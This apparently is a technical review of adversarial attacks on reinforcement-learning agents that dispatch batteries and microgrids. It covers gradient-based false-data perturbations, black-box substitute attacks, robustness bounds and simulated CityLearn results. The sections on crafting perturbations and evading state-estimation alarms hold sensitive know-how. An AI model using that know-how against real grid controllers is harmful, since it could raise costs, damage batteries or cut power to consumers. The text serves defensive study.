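# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents for economic dispatch and microgrid energy management

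## How a learned dispatch agent works and where false data enters

Economic dispatch means deciding which power sources should run, and at what output, to meet demand at the lowest cost. A 2005 US law defines it as operating generators "to produce energy at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers" within the limits of power plants and transmission lines (GovInfo). The usual tool is mathematical optimisation, but researchers have also tried deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its decisions by trial and error against a numerical score. A dispatch agent is a network trained this way to set generator output, battery power or grid purchases at each time step.

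The agent relies on prices, load, forecasts, solar output and the battery's state of charge, which is the energy stored in it as a share of its capacity. Someone who can falsify these data can change what the agent does without altering the agent itself. The agent would then issue an order based on false conditions, and the order would take effect in the real system. This could lead to a higher electricity bill, a battery that wears out early, an overloaded line or consumers without power. Research on such attacks has to determine which of these consequences are realistic, and the answer depends a good deal on how the agent, the battery and the network fit together.

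### Dispatch in a microgrid

Much of the work on dispatch agents concerns microgrids. Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues define a microgrid in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) as a local power grid that can run synchronized with the main network or on its own, which is called islanded mode. Microgrids commonly combine solar panels, small gas turbines or fuel cells with a battery and some flexible loads.

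A mistake has different consequences in grid-connected and islanded modes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Microgrid Optimization Strategy Considering Priority Flexible Demand Side* (Sang, Sun and Kou, 2022) models a grid-connected microgrid in which the main grid immediately supplies missing energy and takes any surplus, up to a limit on the power exchanged. The microgrid therefore buys energy to cover a shortage. An islanded microgrid has no such supplier, so its controller must cover a shortage from the battery or a generator, or else disconnect some consumers.

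A battery can save money when electricity prices vary, but only if it charges and discharges at the right hours. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (Hussain, Samar and colleagues, 2026) uses a year of data from a commercial site in Portugal, with a tariff of €0.09 per kilowatt-hour at night, €0.20 at peak hours and €0.10 at other times. The modelled battery stores 200 kWh and loses 5% of the energy when charging and another 5% when discharging. A kilowatt-hour bought at night therefore replaces about 0.9 kWh of peak purchases, worth €0.18, for a saving of roughly €0.09. Storing surplus solar output for the evening peak saves even more, because that output would otherwise sell for only €0.055 per kilowatt-hour.

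Microgrid engineers usually divide control into three levels, which Salaorni and colleagues describe. Primary control keeps the system stable from moment to moment and shares power among devices. Secondary control corrects deviations in voltage and frequency. Tertiary control handles the economics, meaning the use of the battery and the exchange with the main grid. A dispatch agent takes over this third level, which works slowly. Hussain and colleagues' agent, for example, acts every 15 minutes, and the faster levels keep running whatever the agent decides.

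### The task as a Markov decision process

Researchers write the agent's task as a Markov decision process, a standard description of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It consists of states s, actions a, probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, a reward r at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. A policy π turns each state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected value of

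r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The true transition probabilities for weather, demand and market prices are unknown, so the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights using many recorded steps, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A small change in the discount factor, γ, can greatly change how much later rewards count. With 96 steps in a day, a reward one day ahead keeps about 91% of its value when γ is 0.999, but only 38% when γ is 0.99. Hussain and colleagues chose 0.999 because a low γ pushes the policy towards short-term decisions, and charging a battery at night brings a reward only much later.

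Salaorni and colleagues give a compact example of the whole design. Their agent reads the state of charge, the battery's temperature, the buying and selling prices, and the time of day and year. It also reads demand and generation from the previous step, as estimates of the current values. Its action is a single number a between 0 and 1, which divides the net power, generation minus demand, between the battery and the main grid:

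battery power = a × net power

grid power = (1 − a) × net power

With a surplus of 40 kW and a = 0.75, the battery takes 30 kW and the microgrid sells 10 kW to the grid. With a deficit of 40 kW, the battery supplies 30 kW and the microgrid buys the other 10 kW. The reward is the net income from trading, minus the cost of battery wear and a weighted penalty whenever the chosen action would break a charge or power limit. The model calculates the cost of wear by dividing the fraction of battery health lost by the fraction available before the end of the battery's life, then multiplying by the replacement cost. For a battery that costs €100,000 and reaches the end of its life at 80% health, each percentage point of lost health costs €5,000.

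Other designs have the same basic structure but different components. Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) schedule electricity, gas and heat together in *Enhancing Cyber-Resilience in Integrated Energy System Scheduling with Demand Response*.

| Study | What the agent reads | What it sets | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaorni and colleagues | State of charge, battery temperature, prices, last demand and generation, time | Share of net power that goes to or comes from the battery | Trading result minus battery wear and limit penalty |
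| Hussain and colleagues | State of charge, tariff, load, solar output, time | Battery charge or discharge power | Negative electricity cost |
| Li and colleagues | Charge of electricity and heat stores, grid prices, wind output, three kinds of load, hour | Gas turbine, electric boiler, power-to-gas unit, retail prices | Profit minus penalties for abrupt changes and imbalance |
| Sang and colleagues | Load, price, battery charge, temperature, generation, state of thermostat-controlled loads | One of 80 combinations of price level, thermostat control and storage action | Revenue minus cost |

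The actions available to an agent limit what an attacker can achieve. Salaorni and colleagues' agent can only divide an existing surplus or deficit, so no false reading could make it fill the battery from the grid at peak prices. Hussain and colleagues' agent could make that mistake because it can order up to 200 kW in either direction at any time. The agent in *AutoGrid AI* (2025) sets battery, fuel-cell and generator power and also decides whether the microgrid runs as an island, so false data could alter the microgrid's connection to the main grid.

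A penalty in the reward does not protect a full battery when false data show it as half empty. The penalty shapes the network during training, and a well-trained agent will avoid overcharging a battery, but it relies on its data to tell when the battery is full.

Li and colleagues formalize this gap between the world and the data as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary v replaces the true state s with a false one, v(s). The agent chooses its action from π(a | v(s)), while the physical system evolves from s. They also bound the resulting loss of performance in terms of how far the false data shift the agent's choice of action.

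### Why researchers use learned agents, and who runs them

The main alternative is to optimise repeatedly. A model predictive controller uses forecasts for the coming hours to compute the cheapest schedule that respects the limits, carries out the first part, then recomputes with newer data. *Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series in Battery Energy Management* (2026) notes that such schemes rely on forecasts of consumption, solar output and prices. The argument for learned agents starts from this reliance. According to *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), they need no explicit system model or precise forecasts. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, also links interest in reinforcement learning for battery trading to the difficulty of predicting prices.

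The argument holds up better in some cases than in others. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) compared controllers in one simulator, using a score that combines energy losses and broken constraints, where lower is better. Predictive control scored 14.4 with perfect forecasts and 127.7 when it assumed that conditions would stay constant. An agent trained with soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, scored close to predictive control with perfect forecasts. In that setting, predictive control depended heavily on forecast quality, and the learned agent avoided that problem.

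Hussain and colleagues found the reverse at a Portuguese site, where their soft actor-critic agent cost €1,284 more than having no battery at all. Optimisation with perfect knowledge of the year would have saved the site €7,734, or 24.6% of its bill, and a predictive controller that assumed each day would repeat the one before achieved 99.2% of that saving. The result is weak evidence against learned dispatch in general, because it comes from one agent with one year of training data and a fixed tariff that left no price to forecast. It does show that an agent can misuse a battery without being attacked, since this one charged and discharged unnecessarily and at the wrong hours. A study of attacks therefore has to measure the adversarial regret, which is the performance an agent loses under attack compared with the same agent on true data.

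There is little evidence that learned dispatch agents are in actual use. Most energy management models have been tested only on simplified testbeds or synthetic data, according to *Energy Management Under Uncertainty for Hybrid Microgrids* (Moazzen, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a review that also covers commercial products. One supplier, Ageto, has installed more than 50 of its microgrid controllers since 2017, and several larger manufacturers advertise AI features, but "AI" can mean forecasting or conventional optimisation as well as reinforcement learning. In Eurelectric's *ESB battery dispatch optimisation for grid flexibility*, machine-learning forecasts and an optimisation model produce recommendations for human traders. Energy-Storage.news' *Enspired integrates battery health analytics into AI-driven BESS trading platform* describes a firm that trades for large batteries in several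 European countries and runs 8,000 to 10,000 virtual optimisation tests a day, but these details don't show which learning method it uses. Reinforcement learning has controlled heating and cooling in real houses, as described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025). For battery and generator dispatch, the attack literature is mostly about a technology still in development.

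### How an attacker computes false data

In power engineering, false data injection means inserting fabricated values into real-time measurements so that operators or their software make wrong decisions. Control centres can partly defend against this with state estimation, in which software fits a physical model of the network to all the measurements and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch exceeds a threshold. A careful attacker can avoid the alarm by changing several readings together so that they still agree with one another and the mismatch stays small. Prices can't be checked against a physical model in this way because no set of meter readings determines what they should be.

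An adversarial perturbation is a change to a network's input, often small, that an attacker computes to cause a large change in its output. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any one input, usually expressed as a fraction of that input's normalised range. With a budget of 0.05, an attacker could shift the charge reading of a 200 kWh battery by up to 10 kWh, and a price that ranges from €0.09 to €0.20 by about half a cent.

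The simplest computation is the fast gradient sign method. Let J(s) be a score that rises as the agent's action becomes more useful to the attacker. The false observation is

s′ = s + ε · sign(∇J(s))

The gradient ∇J shows whether raising or lowering each input increases the score, and the attacker moves every input by the full budget ε in that direction. If the score were a linear function of the inputs, this would be the best possible choice, and the score would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. In an invented example, an agent's discharge order, on a scale from −1 to 1, rises by 0.8 per unit of normalised price and by 0.5 per unit of state of charge, and falls by 0.3 per unit of forecast solar output. With ε = 0.05, the attacker raises the price and charge readings and lowers the solar forecast, which increases the order by 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.08, or 16 kW on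 a 200 kW battery. These small effects add up, so an attacker can change the order more when the agent reads dozens of inputs.

Neural networks are not linear, and one large step can miss the best point. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. Starting from the true observation, or from a random point within the budget, the attacker repeats

sₖ₊₁ = Π[sₖ + α · sign(∇J(sₖ))]

where α is the step size and the projection Π pulls any input that has moved too far back to within ε of its true value.

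*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tested both the one-step and the iterated attack on an agent that regulates grid voltage, a related task in which the agent also controls batteries. Both attacks could change the voltage readings by up to 0.1, and the iterated attack ran for 20 steps of 0.0125. Voltage violations over the test rose from 650 on clean data to 3,000 under the one-step attack and 5,437 under the iterated one. But the agent's reward fell further under the one-step attack, from −7.11 to −23.34, than under the iterated attack, which lowered it to −19.96. A study that reports only reward could therefore misjudge which attack causes more voltage violations.

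Limiting each input separately also permits combinations that could not occur. An attack may shift the time of day without changing the solar output to match, which a simple plausibility check would catch. Results from gradient attacks are best read as evidence of what the network is vulnerable to, but they leave open whether anyone could deliver those exact numbers.

### Kinds of attacker

Computing the gradient in either formula requires the network's weights. An attacker who has them is called a white-box attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the white-box case as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. It considers this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls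 in between.

Black-box attackers can still use gradients. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024), the attacker records a battery agent's past observations and actions, trains a substitute network to imitate the agent, and uses the substitute's gradients to compute perturbations. This black-box attack needs larger distortions than a white-box one for a similar effect.

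Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack tries to change the agent's action in any way, which for a battery may only mean charging slightly more or less, with little harm done. A targeted attack tries to make the agent take a particular action. To find the most harmful action at each step, Broda-Milian and colleagues train a second agent on the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so that it learns to maximise power use. They then search for a perturbation that makes the victim take the same action as the second agent.

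All of this happens at run time, after training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data from which the agent learns, such as historical prices and loads, so that it makes poor decisions even when its later readings are correct. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a response to some pattern during training and presents the pattern at run time. In their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also cover attacks on rewards, actions and the model itself, but find that most research concerns attacks that manipulate what the agent reads or the environment around it. They also note that an attack may take several steps to have an effect. For example, a false price at noon may cause harm in the evening, when the battery is empty.

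False values can enter through sensors, the communication links that carry their readings, or external data feeds such as price and weather services. Broda-Milian and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to the agent's observations. They argue that altering observations takes less access than taking over the controller and commanding the battery directly, and may conceal the cause. This seems right for a price feed, which the site's owner does not run, but is less convincing for a sensor wired to the same cabinet as the battery.

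### From a false reading to a harm

Economic harm means higher operating cost or lower profit while the system stays within its physical limits. A physical violation is a breach of such a limit, for example on voltage, line flow or battery charge, or a failure to supply load. Battery misuse covers charging at the wrong time, needless cycling, and operation near or beyond the charge limits. It overlaps with the other two harms because excessive cycling within the limits wears the battery out early, so the owner has to pay for a replacement, and exceeding the limits is a physical violation.

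The kind of harm a false reading causes depends on the systems between the agent and the equipment. Software first clips the agent's order to a feasible value. The battery management system, which is responsible for the battery's safety, can then refuse the order. If it accepts, the power electronics move energy in or out of the cells. Salaorni and colleagues clip their agent's actions in training because the battery management system would disallow the unsafe ones.

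The protection each of these checks provides depends on where it gets its data. Suppose a 200 kWh battery is 95% full, but a false reading puts it at 50%. Clipping software that uses the false reading will accept an order to add 100 kWh, although there is room for only 10 kWh. A battery management system with its own measurements will stop the charging when the battery is full. Equipment that enforces limits from its own measurements, whatever the agent orders, is independent protection, though field evidence is needed to show how dependably it works in installed systems. Simulations often omit this protection or build the limits into the simulated battery so that no order can break them, and this choice can determine in advance whether a study finds physical violations.

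Battery protection does not protect cables or transformers, whose loading depends on several devices at once. It can also shift the harm elsewhere. If false data lead an agent to empty the battery by late afternoon, the management system will correctly refuse to discharge it further. A grid-connected site must then buy its evening electricity at the peak price, while an islanded site must cut off some consumers unless a generator can cover the shortfall.

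## How much a false price, forecast or charge reading can cost

A hypothetical battery illustrates the scale of the possible costs. It has 100 kWh of usable capacity, can charge or discharge at up to 50 kW, and loses 10% of the energy when charging and another 10% when discharging. The site buys and sells electricity at €0.10 per kWh in cheap hours and €0.30 in expensive ones. All euro amounts for this battery are illustrative.

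To fill the battery, the site buys 100 / 0.9 = 111.1 kWh, which costs €11.11 in cheap hours. The full battery then delivers 100 × 0.9 = 90 kWh, worth €27.00 in expensive hours, so one correct cycle earns €15.89. If false data lead the agent to do the opposite, the site pays €33.33 to fill the battery in expensive hours and gets €9.00 for emptying it in cheap ones, a loss of €24.33. The adversarial regret is the gap between the two results, €40.22. For a battery of capacity E with one-way efficiency η, the gap is

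E × (η + 1/η) × (high price − low price)

The middle factor is 2.01 here and stays close to 2 for any efficient battery, so a fully reversed cycle costs about twice the capacity times the price difference. For the 200 kWh battery at Hussain and colleagues' Portuguese site, where night and peak prices differ by €0.11 per kWh, that is about €44. Even an attacker who controls every reading can't cause a larger loss in a single cycle, because the battery's capacity and the price difference limit it.

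Extra cycles raise this ceiling slowly. Filling the battery takes 2.2 hours and emptying it takes 1.8, so about six cycles fit in a day, but each reversed cycle needs an expensive period followed by a cheap one. A cycle at a constant price wastes only the 21.1 kWh lost in conversion, which is worth €2.11 at the low price. If the expensive period lasts just long enough to fill the battery, five more cycles at the low price in the remaining hours add about €10.50, bringing the day's regret to about €51.

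### Why the order of the hours matters more than the price level

To schedule well, an agent needs to know which hours are cheap and whether the price difference covers the cost of energy losses. If a battery loses 10% of the energy when charging and 10% when discharging, a cycle is profitable whenever the expensive price is more than 1.23 times the cheap one. Many false prices don't change the agent's decision about when to charge and discharge.

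| Prices the agent reads (cheap hour / expensive hour) | Best schedule for those prices | Result at the true prices |
|---|---|---|
| €0.10 / €0.30 (true) | Charge in the cheap hour, discharge in the expensive one | +€15.89 |
| €0.20 / €0.60 (both doubled) | The same | +€15.89 |
| €0.20 / €0.40 (both raised by €0.10) | The same | +€15.89 |
| €0.25 / €0.30 | Leave the battery idle | €0 |
| €0.30 / €0.10 (swapped) | The reverse | −€24.33 |

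An attacker would have to falsify prices by a large amount to reverse a well-computed schedule, raising the cheap price and lowering the expensive one by more than €0.12 each, about 60% of the price range. A perturbation budget of 0.05 allows a shift of only one cent, which would not change the schedule in this example. In a market with a different price every hour, a one-cent shift could make the scheduler swap two hours with nearly equal prices, but the swap would cost very little because the prices are so close. If no price is off by more than δ, a scheduler that finds the best plan for the false prices loses at most δ times the total energy traded under that plan and the best plan for the true prices. For one full cycle under each plan and an error of one cent, this limit is €4.02.

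A neural network has no such guarantee, and a gradient attack might reverse its battery command by changing the price by one cent. Arithmetic can't show whether trained agents are that fragile.

Some indirect evidence suggests that price levels matter less than their order. Cao, Harrold and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Energy Storage Arbitrage*, trained an agent on UK wholesale prices from 2015 and tested it on prices from 2016, with five batteries of 200 kWh each. The agent received a 24-hour price forecast and the state of charge. The researchers had capped the highest and lowest 15% of prices in the forecasting model's data, which removed the extremes. Even so, perfect knowledge of prices would have raised profit by only 4.63%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to accurate forecasts, but a forecast with capped prices can still rank most hours correctly, which may be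 all the agent needs. Ordinary forecast errors are a mild test, though, because an attacker could choose errors that put the hours in the wrong order.

### A false load forecast

A false load forecast can force a site to buy energy at the balancing price, which market participants pay for energy beyond what they scheduled. Suppose the site buys its evening energy in advance, and an attacker lowers the forecast for one expensive hour from 100 kW to 60 kW. The agent buys 60 kWh, but the site uses 100 kWh and has to buy the other 40 kWh at the balancing price. At an assumed €0.50 per kWh, those 40 kWh cost €20 instead of the €12 they would have cost in advance, so the false forecast adds €8. If the balancing price reached €3.00 in an hour of scarcity, it would add €108. The loss is capped by the forecast error multiplied by the difference between the balancing price and the advance price, not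 by the size of the battery. That price difference can be far larger than the usual difference between day and night prices.

A charged battery would reduce the loss. It could deliver the missing 40 kWh from 44.4 kWh of stored energy, and the cost would then be whatever that energy could have earned later.

The same false forecast could also overload the site's grid connection, even if the battery stays within all its own limits. With a connection limit of 120 kW and a forecast load of 60 kW, charging the battery at 50 kW appears safe. But the actual load is 100 kW, so the connection carries 150 kW unless something measures the flow and intervenes.

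### A false state of charge

Suppose the battery reads 60% of its usable capacity but is actually at the lowest charge its management system allows. For the next expensive hour, the agent orders a discharge of 50 kW, which would draw 55.6 kWh of the apparent 60 kWh. The battery delivers nothing, so a grid-connected site buys the missing 50 kWh for €15. An islanded site has 50 kW of load without supply for an hour, unless a generator can take over.

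The adversarial regret may be less than the €15 bill. With a true reading and a few cheap hours beforehand, the agent would have charged the battery, buying 61.7 kWh for €6.17, so the false reading cost €8.83. If there was no chance to charge, an agent with true data would also have paid €15, and the attack cost nothing. In an islanded microgrid, a true reading would also have been useful as advance warning, because the operator could have started a generator or chosen which loads to disconnect.

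A charge reading that is too low leaves the battery idle. If a full battery reads as empty when the expensive period begins, the site misses €27.00 in sales but keeps the energy, which saves it €11.11 on the next charge. The net loss is €15.89, the profit from one cycle.

### The cost of wear

Needless cycling also wears out the battery. To calculate the cost of wear per kilowatt-hour charged or discharged, Cao and colleagues divide the capacity lost in a simulated week by the total energy charged and discharged that week, then multiply by the battery's cost per kWh. If the illustrative battery costs €200 per kWh and loses 20% of its capacity over 5,000 full cycles, each cycle destroys 0.004 kWh of capacity, worth €0.80. Salaorni and colleagues' method gives €4.00 for the same cycle because it assumes the battery is retired at 80% of its original capacity, which spreads the full purchase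 price over those 5,000 cycles. The choice of formula therefore changes the reported cost of battery misuse by a factor of five.

Wear does not affect the €40 swing, because a correct cycle and a reversed one move the same energy and so cause the same wear. It matters when an attack adds cycles. At €4.00 per cycle, five pointless cycles add about €20 in wear to the €10.50 they lose in energy, which raises the regret for the worst day from €51 to about €71. Wear has a modest effect in normal operation. Leaving it out of the reward changed the profit of Cao and colleagues' agent by 5.13%.

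### The worst attack on a given agent

These calculations assume that false data make the agent issue exactly the wrong command. How a particular agent reacts depends on its policy, and the state-adversarial Markov decision process can be used to calculate the worst case. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, and Li and colleagues later applied it to energy scheduling. The adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state s, and it must choose its false state from a permitted set B(s) around s. For a battery, B(s) could include every combination of price, forecast and charge readings within ε of the true ones.

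For a fixed policy π, the lowest value that the adversary can force, Ṽ, satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

Here ŝ is the false state that the agent reads. Applying the formula repeatedly to any initial guess for Ṽ converges to the correct value, because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. A model with 11 charge levels, 24 hours and two prices has 528 states, few enough for an exact calculation. Zhang and colleagues also prove that finding the best attack on a fixed agent is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the actions are false observations and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The algorithms that train dispatch agents can therefore also train attacks on them.

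Zhang and colleagues illustrate the possible damage with an example that has three states and two actions. In each state one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and the right action in one state is wrong in the other two. With γ = 0.99, the best policy has a value of 100, but an adversary that can report any state as any other reduces that to zero. A policy that picks actions at random has a value of 50 with or without the attack, because its actions don't depend on the reported state. In dispatch, a fixed timetable that charges at night and discharges in the evening is a better defence of the same kind. It doesn't use price data, so false prices can't affect it, and it still earns most of the available profit where prices follow a regular daily pattern.

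Zhang and colleagues use the example to show that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state when there is an adversary. They considered only policies that use the current observation alone. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, extend the analysis to agents that remember earlier observations. Memory can raise the reward, since an agent may detect a pattern in the false data, but they prove that a policy that is best from every starting state can still fail to exist. Their method computes a nearly optimal strategy for a given distribution of starting states.

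### How informative the performance bound is

Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on the loss that doesn't require solving for the worst attack:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α × max over s and ŝ of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

V is the agent's value on true data, and D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. If an agent discharges with probability 0.9 on the true reading and 0.6 on the false one, and otherwise stays idle, the distance is 0.3. The published constant is

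α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max|R|

where max|R| is the largest reward or cost possible in one step.

This constant is slightly too small. The proof starts from a theorem by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, that compares the returns of any two policies. The theorem divides its first term by 1 − γ, and Zhang and colleagues' version omits the division. With the division restored, the two terms add up to

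2/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)² = 2/(1 − γ)²

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) call the original constant incorrect and arrive at this value in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.95, which Li and colleagues use for hourly scheduling, α rises from 762 to 800 times max|R|.

A small example shows that the published bound can fail. An agent earns 1 per step while it acts correctly, but loses 1 per step forever once it makes a mistake. On true data it makes no mistakes, and its value at γ = 0.95 is 20. If false data give it a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, its value falls by 0.785. The published bound allows a fall of at most 0.762, while the corrected bound allows 0.800. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) still uses the old constant, but its conclusion that removing weights from a network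 can only tighten the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

For dispatch, the looseness of the bound matters much more than the correction. At γ = 0.95, discounted rewards can add up to at most 20 times max|R| in either direction, so no attack can reduce the total by more than 40 times max|R|. The corrected bound, 800 times the distance times max|R|, is tighter than that trivial limit only when the distance is below 5%. In general the threshold is 1 − γ, which is 0.1% for the discount factor of 0.999 in Hussain and colleagues' study.

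In the battery example, the largest hourly cost is 50 kWh × €0.30 = €15. If false data change the agent's choice by a distance of 10%, the bound allows a loss of up to €1,200, which is twice the trivial limit of €600 and about thirty times the cost of a fully reversed cycle. Many agents draw their orders from a bell curve, and for them a distance of 5% means that the average moves by one eighth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 5 kW, that is about 0.6 kW on a 50 kW battery. For an agent with no randomness, any change of action counts as a distance of 100%, even one from 30 kW to 31 kW.

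The bound is so loose because it has to cover tasks in which one mistake is permanent, as in the example above. A battery in the wrong state can recover within about two hours. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, take this into account through the gap in value between the best and worst states:

loss ≤ D × [γ/(1 − γ) × gap + 2/(1 − γ) × max|R|]

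D is now the largest distance over all states. With the largest possible gap, this formula also gives 800 times max|R| at γ = 0.95, which supports the corrected constant. In the battery example the gap is only about €27, which is how much more a full battery is worth than an empty one at the start of the expensive period. The bracket is therefore about €1,113 instead of €12,000, so a distance of 10% limits the loss to about €111.

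Andam and colleagues replace the largest distance with its average over the states that the agent visits on true data, which can also tighten the bound. If false data shift the agent's choice by 50% in one hour of the day and not at all in the others, the average is roughly 2%, low enough for the bound to be informative. Pedley and colleagues instead express the bound in terms of ε and a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and they acknowledge that it can be loose in practice. For an agent with a discrete set of actions, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, their bound is informative only if that limit is below about 4. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) develops guaranteed minimums for the expected utility of an agent's total reward under bounded false observations, with tests on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement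 problem.

The 2020 bound has been more useful for guiding training than for forecasting losses. An agent whose actions change less when its inputs change has a smaller D, and Li and colleagues built their hardened scheduling agent on that idea. Calculating from capacity and prices gives a much better forecast of losses in euros. The bound also covers only the reward, and the same loss of reward could mean an expensive hour or an overcharged battery, depending on how the designer weighted the penalties.

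### Why a constraint check needs its own measurements

A software check can fail to block an unsafe order if it uses the same false charge reading as the agent. Cao and colleagues' model has a check that limits charging and discharging power according to how far the current charge is from its upper and lower limits, and it uses the same charge reading as the agent.

Better programming can't remove this weakness. If all the other data match, the check receives identical inputs whether a battery is at 60% charge or is at its minimum and an attacker has changed the reading to 60%. It therefore has to give the same answer in both cases. Approving a discharge would take the depleted battery below its limit, while refusing would leave the charged battery idle and could cut off consumers unnecessarily in an islanded microgrid.

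To guarantee safety from falsified data, a check must approve only orders that would be safe in every state that could have produced the reading. This is practical when the error has a known limit. If the charge reading can be off by at most 5 percentage points, the check can keep the battery between 5% and 95% of its usable range, which costs a tenth of the profit, or €1.59 per cycle. If the reading could be anything, the only order that is always safe for the battery is to do nothing.

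Training the agent to respect constraints doesn't solve the problem either. Achiam and colleagues' method limits the expected total constraint cost over time for a policy that acts on the true state. It guarantees nothing about any single hour or about an agent that receives false readings.

Comparing each charge reading with earlier ones can limit the false values an attacker can use. The illustrative battery can gain at most 11.25 kWh in 15 minutes at 50 kW, so simple software could reject a jump from 0% to 60% in that time as physically impossible. But an attacker could raise the reading by one percentage point every 15 minutes and reach 60% in 15 hours. To catch that, the software would have to add up the energy that actually flowed, which again requires a measurement the attacker hasn't altered.

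Independent protection takes its own measurements, so its guarantee holds as long as those readings are genuine and it has the authority to block the agent's order. An attacker who changes the charge value between the battery management system and the agent misleads only the agent, but falsifying the sensors that feed the management system misleads the protection too. Only experiments with falsified measurements can show how real battery electronics respond.

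## Simulated attacks on battery-scheduling agents in buildings

Calculations can put an upper limit on the cost of a wrong battery command, but experiments on a trained agent are needed to show how easily false data cause one. In 2024, Broda-Milian and colleagues ran detailed experiments of this kind on an agent controlling a single house's battery in CityLearn, an open simulator for energy management in buildings. They found that an attack could change nearly every action the agent took in a year and still cancel less than half of its savings.

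### One house and its battery

The house came from CityLearn's 2022 competition, which used recorded data from a Californian study of homes with solar panels. The agent acts once an hour for a simulated year and reads 31 inputs. Six encode the time, and 16 give the current temperature, humidity and sunlight and their forecasts for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. The other nine are the carbon intensity of grid electricity, the household load, solar output, the battery's state of charge, net consumption, and the current and forecast prices.

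The main victim agent chose among 20 levels of charging and discharging. It learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in each update. The researchers also attacked a soft actor-critic agent, which could choose any level in a continuous range. *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), the master's thesis on which the paper is based, reports that the reward penalised only energy drawn from the grid. Prices were among the inputs but not part of the reward, so the experiments provide better evidence about false load and charge readings than about false prices.

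CityLearn reports each result as an index, the house's score divided by the score of the same house without a battery or controller, so 1.0 means no benefit and lower is better. On true data, the PPO agent scored 0.88 for electricity consumption, a saving of 12%, and 0.89 for average daily peak. Its ramping index, which adds up the changes in net load from hour to hour, was 1.09, so the battery made the demand on the grid slightly less smooth. Broda-Milian evaluated the agents on the same recorded year used for training, and the savings might be smaller in a different year.

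### When nearly every action changes

The researchers first tried two untargeted white-box attacks. The auto-conjugate gradient attack searches for the largest effect within a fixed perturbation budget. The Brendel and Bethge attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest input change that alters the agent's action.

| Condition | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
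| True data | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Untargeted, auto-conjugate gradient | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Untargeted, Brendel and Bethge | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Targeted, Brendel and Bethge | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The untargeted attacks changed about 99% of the agent's actions but raised consumption by only 3 to 5 points, which is between a quarter and two fifths of the saving. In the thesis, Broda-Milian attributes this small effect to how little each action changed. On average, the false action was only two or three of the 20 levels away from the original. The agent usually still charged when it should have, only somewhat more or less, and the attacks switched it between charging and discharging in just 6% to 8% of hours.

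A battery's limited capacity also offsets small charging errors. If the battery charges a little too much at 11 a.m., it has less room at noon, and by evening it holds about as much energy as it would have without the error.

For the same reason, Broda-Milian found that an attack that altered the data only in hours to which the agent assigned a high value did no more damage than an attack on randomly chosen hours. Researchers had first tried the method in the video game Pong, where one wrong move at the right moment loses a point, but the simulated house had no moments when a single wrong action mattered that much.

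### How one battery can triple the consumption index

The targeted attack, which made the victim copy a second agent trained to maximise grid consumption, raised the index to 3.27. That looks impossible at first, because a battery uses up energy only through conversion losses, but the index counts only imports from the grid:

index = Σ max(0, Eₕ with battery) / Σ max(0, Eₕ without battery)

Eₕ is the house's net consumption in hour h, which is negative when the house exports. The formula replaces every negative value with zero, so exports earn no credit.

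A house that uses 1 kWh in each of two night hours imports 2 kWh without a battery. If a battery takes in 5 kWh in the first hour and releases 5 kWh in the second, the house imports 6 kWh and then exports 4 kWh. Ignoring losses, the house has still used only 2 kWh, but the index is 3.0. The second agent had learned this pattern, alternating between large charges and large discharges.

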